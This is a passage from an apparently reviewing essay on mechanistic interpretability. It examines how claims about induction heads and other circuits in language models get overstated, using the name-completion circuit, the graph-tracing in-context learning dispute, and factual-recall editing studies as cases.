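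Nainani and colleagues then traced two new circuits for the altered sentences. Both used the same 26 heads, added 10 or 20 connections to the original 110, and kept about 77% of the model's margin. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

That is fair for the list of heads, but not for the three-step method, which predicts failure on sentences where the model usually succeeds. The order of the names also plays no part in the method, yet the model's margin was about 2.8 when the right name came first and 1.2 when it came second.

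This is a less obvious drawback of choosing easy tasks. The sentences were so regular that several explanations made the same predictions about them, and the researchers naturally preferred the one a person would have thought of.

### How fair is the complaint about toy tasks?

In 2023 an AI safety researcher criticised this style of work, including the induction-head and name-completion papers. The researcher argued that people in the field keep picking problems whose solution a person could guess, although neural networks are used for problems that people cannot write a program to solve. Success on the first kind of problem might therefore be weak evidence about the second. The researcher also suspected something like p-hacking, because the people publishing these papers did not explain how they had chosen their tasks. If a team tries ten behaviours and publishes the one with a clean circuit,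 readers will overestimate how often clean circuits exist.

The Redwood team had published its reasons, so the charge of secrecy does not fit it. The critic called the case for the mechanisms fairly compelling and objected mainly that they were of little practical use. The critique therefore supports the claim that researchers choose unrepresentative tasks, but not the claim that they misidentify mechanisms.

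Wang and colleagues had already defended their study by comparing it to work on model organisms in biology. Researchers study fruit flies because they are convenient, and much of what they learn applies to other animals. The comparison is reasonable, but biologists check their findings in other species. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that most affected the answer did not attend to the names, which they took as a sign of more complex behaviour.

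The critic accepted that exploratory work on toy problems is valuable but objected to how much of the field's effort it took up. One person who discussed the two posts pointed out that most interpretability research has always used realistic models and tasks, so the complaint applies mainly to the mechanistic branch. Another responded to the critic's demand for automated methods by suggesting that it would be enough if the human labour needed grew much more slowly than the network.

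In its short history of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the first mechanistic work on language models as induction heads, the name-completion circuit, and arithmetic in toy models. A person can write down the rule for each in a line or two, which is good evidence that researchers chose tasks because they were tractable. That choice would be evidence of overattribution only if they had then extended the results to behaviour they had not tested, and the Redwood team warned readers against doing so.

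### What happens to a claim when others repeat it

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence about large models as correlational, and they hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Only some later papers keep these qualifications.

Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, write that Olsson and colleagues (2022) "argue that these heads [induction heads] are the primary mechanism underlying ICL in Transformers". This is an acceptable summary of what Olsson and colleagues believed, but it omits model size and the strength of the evidence. Pouw and colleagues add that Crosbie and Shutova later corroborated the finding, but Crosbie and Shutova made a weaker claim, showing that two models rely on these heads for certain tasks.

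A similar change happened within the speech paper itself, where the abstract states the result more strongly than the results section does. The experiment used SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 with further training on speech. The model saw a few sentences, each as text and then as audio, and had to speak a new sentence. Disabling the 50 heads with the strongest induction pattern led to what the results section calls "a substantial drop", while disabling random heads did much less harm. According to the abstract, disabling the heads "completely removes the model's ICL ability".

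Pouw and colleagues cite no work on function vectors, and they did not check whether any of the 50 heads were also function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt had shown that this overlap can make induction heads look more important than they are, and Llama 2 was among the models they tested. Reading a sentence aloud requires a model to reproduce content from its prompt, so induction heads may well matter a lot, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect is due to induction.

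*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) is more careful. It calls the induction head "the canonical circuit" for language models but limits the head's role to associative recall, which means finding a matching pattern and copying what followed. Repetition may also contribute to the bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters, on extracting features, on circuits and on how models learn. Textbooks have good reason to reuse clear examples, but a newcomer who meets the same mechanism three times might reasonably conclude that it explains more than it does.

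Later accounts can also make induction heads look cruder than their proponents thought they were. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) credit the 2022 paper with posing a debate over whether models infer hidden structure or use "shallow pattern-matching circuits". But Olsson and colleagues had proposed in that paper that induction heads can match quite abstract features.

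These examples show how claims change, but not how often they do. Şahin and colleagues say that the coincidence in training is "widely cited as evidence" that induction heads underlie in-context learning more broadly, but they give no count, and nobody seems to have published one. Joshi and colleagues' pilot study found that about half of the claims it rated could be read too strongly, but it compared each paper's claims with that paper's own methods, not with later citations.

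It would be fairly easy to count how often citations overstate the 2022 work. Researchers could sample papers that cite it and ask raters to place each description on the ladder of claims. They would need to do the same for a less familiar mechanism from around the same time. Scientists drop qualifications whenever they compress a paper into a sentence, so a high rate of overstatement for induction heads alone would not show that familiarity was the cause.

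### A case where copying was the better explanation

In a recent dispute, researchers seem to have overlooked induction heads that accounted for most of a model's behaviour. This would rarely happen if they always favoured the mechanisms they knew.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a sequence of words by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, and gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, only that sequence. They measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

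Accuracy rose as the text got longer, and something striking happened inside the model. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each word and flattened these averages onto the two directions in which they varied most. After enough text, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

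Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues proposed that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to perform the task.

They did consider copying. A model that remembers what followed "apple" earlier can always give a valid answer, because every pair of consecutive words in the text is a pair of neighbours. They calculated how accurate such a model would be if it needed to see a word only once. With $n$ words and a text of length $l$, the chance that a given word has already appeared is

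$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

Neither this curve nor one that required two appearances matched the model's accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the model was "likely engaging in a more intriguing mechanism".

But the formula describes perfect copying. With 16 words, it predicts 99.8% accuracy after 100 tokens, whereas Llama took about 1,000 tokens to reach 90%. Real induction heads are imperfect and may need many examples before they outweigh the model's other predictions about what comes next. The comparison ruled out only flawless memory after one or two examples, so induction remains a possible explanation.

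Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested the copying explanation directly. He ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads with the usual repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero:

| Heads disabled | Approximate accuracy | Grid pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 85% | Not reported |
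| Top 4 induction heads | 60% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% | Disrupted |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against the original explanation. Without the induction heads, the grid pattern remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so the pattern alone is not enough for good performance.

Arditi also proposed a simple origin for the pattern. Previous-token heads add information about the last word to the current one, and in these texts the last word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, the vector for each word therefore contains a little of all its neighbours. He imitated this with 16 random vectors $e_i$, adding to each the average of its neighbours:

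$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors showed no structure before this step and formed a clear grid after it. So an impressive-looking internal map can arise without the model ever working out the layout of the grid.

He acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the text. Real heads also transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it.

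### How much of graph tracing does induction explain?

Arditi's post concludes that induction circuits explain the model's performance well, but its abstract on the conference website says that performance "can be fully explained by induction circuits". The experiments don't support "fully". With the top 32 induction heads disabled, accuracy was still about 40%, compared with 19% for random guessing, and it kept improving as the text got longer. The remaining performance may come from weaker induction heads or from something else.

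In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Jack Ransome (2026) tested whether the grid pattern contributes to accuracy. Removing the three dimensions of the residual stream that held most of the pattern lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions made no difference. Disabling 32 copying heads alone lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the three pattern dimensions as well lowered it to 20%. Ransome concluded that the pattern is part of how the copying heads work.

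This control is too weak. The dimensions that show the grid are also the ones in which the 16 words differ most, so removing them may make it harder for the model to distinguish the words. Induction heads need to do this to find earlier appearances of the current word. Removing three random dimensions out of 4,096 would hardly affect it. A fairer control would remove three other dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but do not show the grid.

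Ransome also misreports the post he is answering. He writes that disabling induction heads destroyed both accuracy and the grid pattern, but the pattern survived, and only disabling previous-token heads disrupted it. This is a small example of overattribution, because it credits induction heads, the more famous half of the circuit, with the role of previous-token heads. His own post is otherwise sceptical of the induction explanation.

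Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that both accounts are partly right. They gave Llama-3.1-8B texts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring of 16 words. The model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring. The researchers interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, and argue that copying could not produce such a preference. But the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so in texts of equal length each connection in the ring appears about 1.5 times as often. A model that copies imperfectly might therefore also learn the ring sooner.

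Their interventions are more informative. They computed the average difference between the model's activations on the two layouts and added it to the activations from new texts about the ring. This moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The model's activations evidently carry some signal about which layout the text is about, and the model uses that signal in its predictions.

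Kowalyshyn and colleagues also transferred late activations from a grid text into a ring text. The model then favoured grid neighbours, even when the ring text had never shown those two words together. The researchers take this as evidence against pure copying. But the grid text had probably shown those pairs, so the model could have looked up the answer there before the researchers transferred the activations.

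If the model had built a usable map, it should be able to do more with it than predict the next word. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models do form such representations on this kind of task but struggle to use them. In one condition, several tokens of instructions came between the walk and the point where the model had to use what it had learned. This fits the view that the pattern is largely a by-product, although a model could also have a real map that it cannot apply flexibly.

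Park and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Two of them, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka, had already co-written a 2025 paper that, according to Kowalyshyn and colleagues, found evidence for both induction and a form of statistical inference. The two sides may therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

On present evidence, induction explains most of the models' performance on graph tracing, and the original paper credited too much of it to a more novel mechanism. A new mechanism makes a more interesting paper than another example of an old one, so explanations can be biased toward novelty as well as familiarity.

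### Factual recall and arithmetic

Two other well-known cases show overattribution without a clear preference for a familiar mechanism. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues scrambled the subject of prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then restored activations one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Activations from MLP blocks in the middle layers were especially effective, and the researchers could change the model's answers about a fact by editing weights there. These results made it natural to conclude that the model stores the fact in those layers.

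Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the connection between the two results in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The restoration experiment gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where restoration had little effect. The original measurements held up, but many people had drawn a stronger conclusion than the measurements supported. They had read too much into a method, rather than giving undeserved credit to a previously known mechanism.

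The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a small transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, had learned a neat trigonometric method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that language models use a much messier method, in which many neurons each follow a simple rule, such as favouring answers within a certain range. About three months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that several language models do use a trigonometric method for addition. The method found in the small transformer therefore explains part of how language models do arithmetic, but not all of it.

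### Other ways to explain the pattern

Changes in the meaning of words can lead to overattribution even if nobody prefers the familiar mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports, from tests on eight small models, that induction circuits are "causally implicated" in in-context learning. The researchers disabled the strongest induction head in each model and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads. The effect was significant in three of the models, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

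The researchers measured in-context learning by how well a model completes a copied sequence. It is hardly surprising that heads which copy help with this, and the result doesn't show whether they help a model learn a task from demonstrations. The researchers also disabled the MLP block in the same layer, which lowered the score as much as disabling the head did, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the score dropped by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. For this reason, they deliberately kept their claim narrow. But a reader who takes "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning will still think they claimed more than they did.

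The meaning of "induction" has widened too. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* proves that a two-layer induction circuit can use partial matches. It can compare the current stretch of text with every earlier one and give exponentially more weight to those that share more words with it, even if the shared words are not next to each other. This extension of the idea is legitimate, but when a term covers more behaviour, old claims that use it can seem better supported without any new evidence about the heads in a real model.

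Reliance on small models is harder to separate from streetlight bias, because researchers use small models largely because they are easier to study. But a university group that cannot afford thousands of ablations on a large model may also choose a small one without believing that the two work alike. The group shows the bias if it then writes as if they do. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for small and large models, as careful researchers who rely on small models should.

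The most charitable explanation is that this was ordinary science. Researchers proposed the best mechanism they had in 2022, others discovered function vectors in 2023, and a direct comparison, which was impossible before there were two mechanisms to compare, followed in 2025. Those who corrected the claim also used the field's usual tools, ablation and activation patching, which suggests that these tools can help researchers detect a wrong explanation as well as lead them to one.

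If the mistake was an ordinary first guess, descriptions of induction heads should become more modest as the newer results spread. If it came from familiarity with the mechanism, the strong claim should persist even among people who have read those results. Pouw and colleagues repeat the strong claim in 2026, but they cite none of the research on function vectors, so corrections may simply have been slow to reach their neighbouring field.
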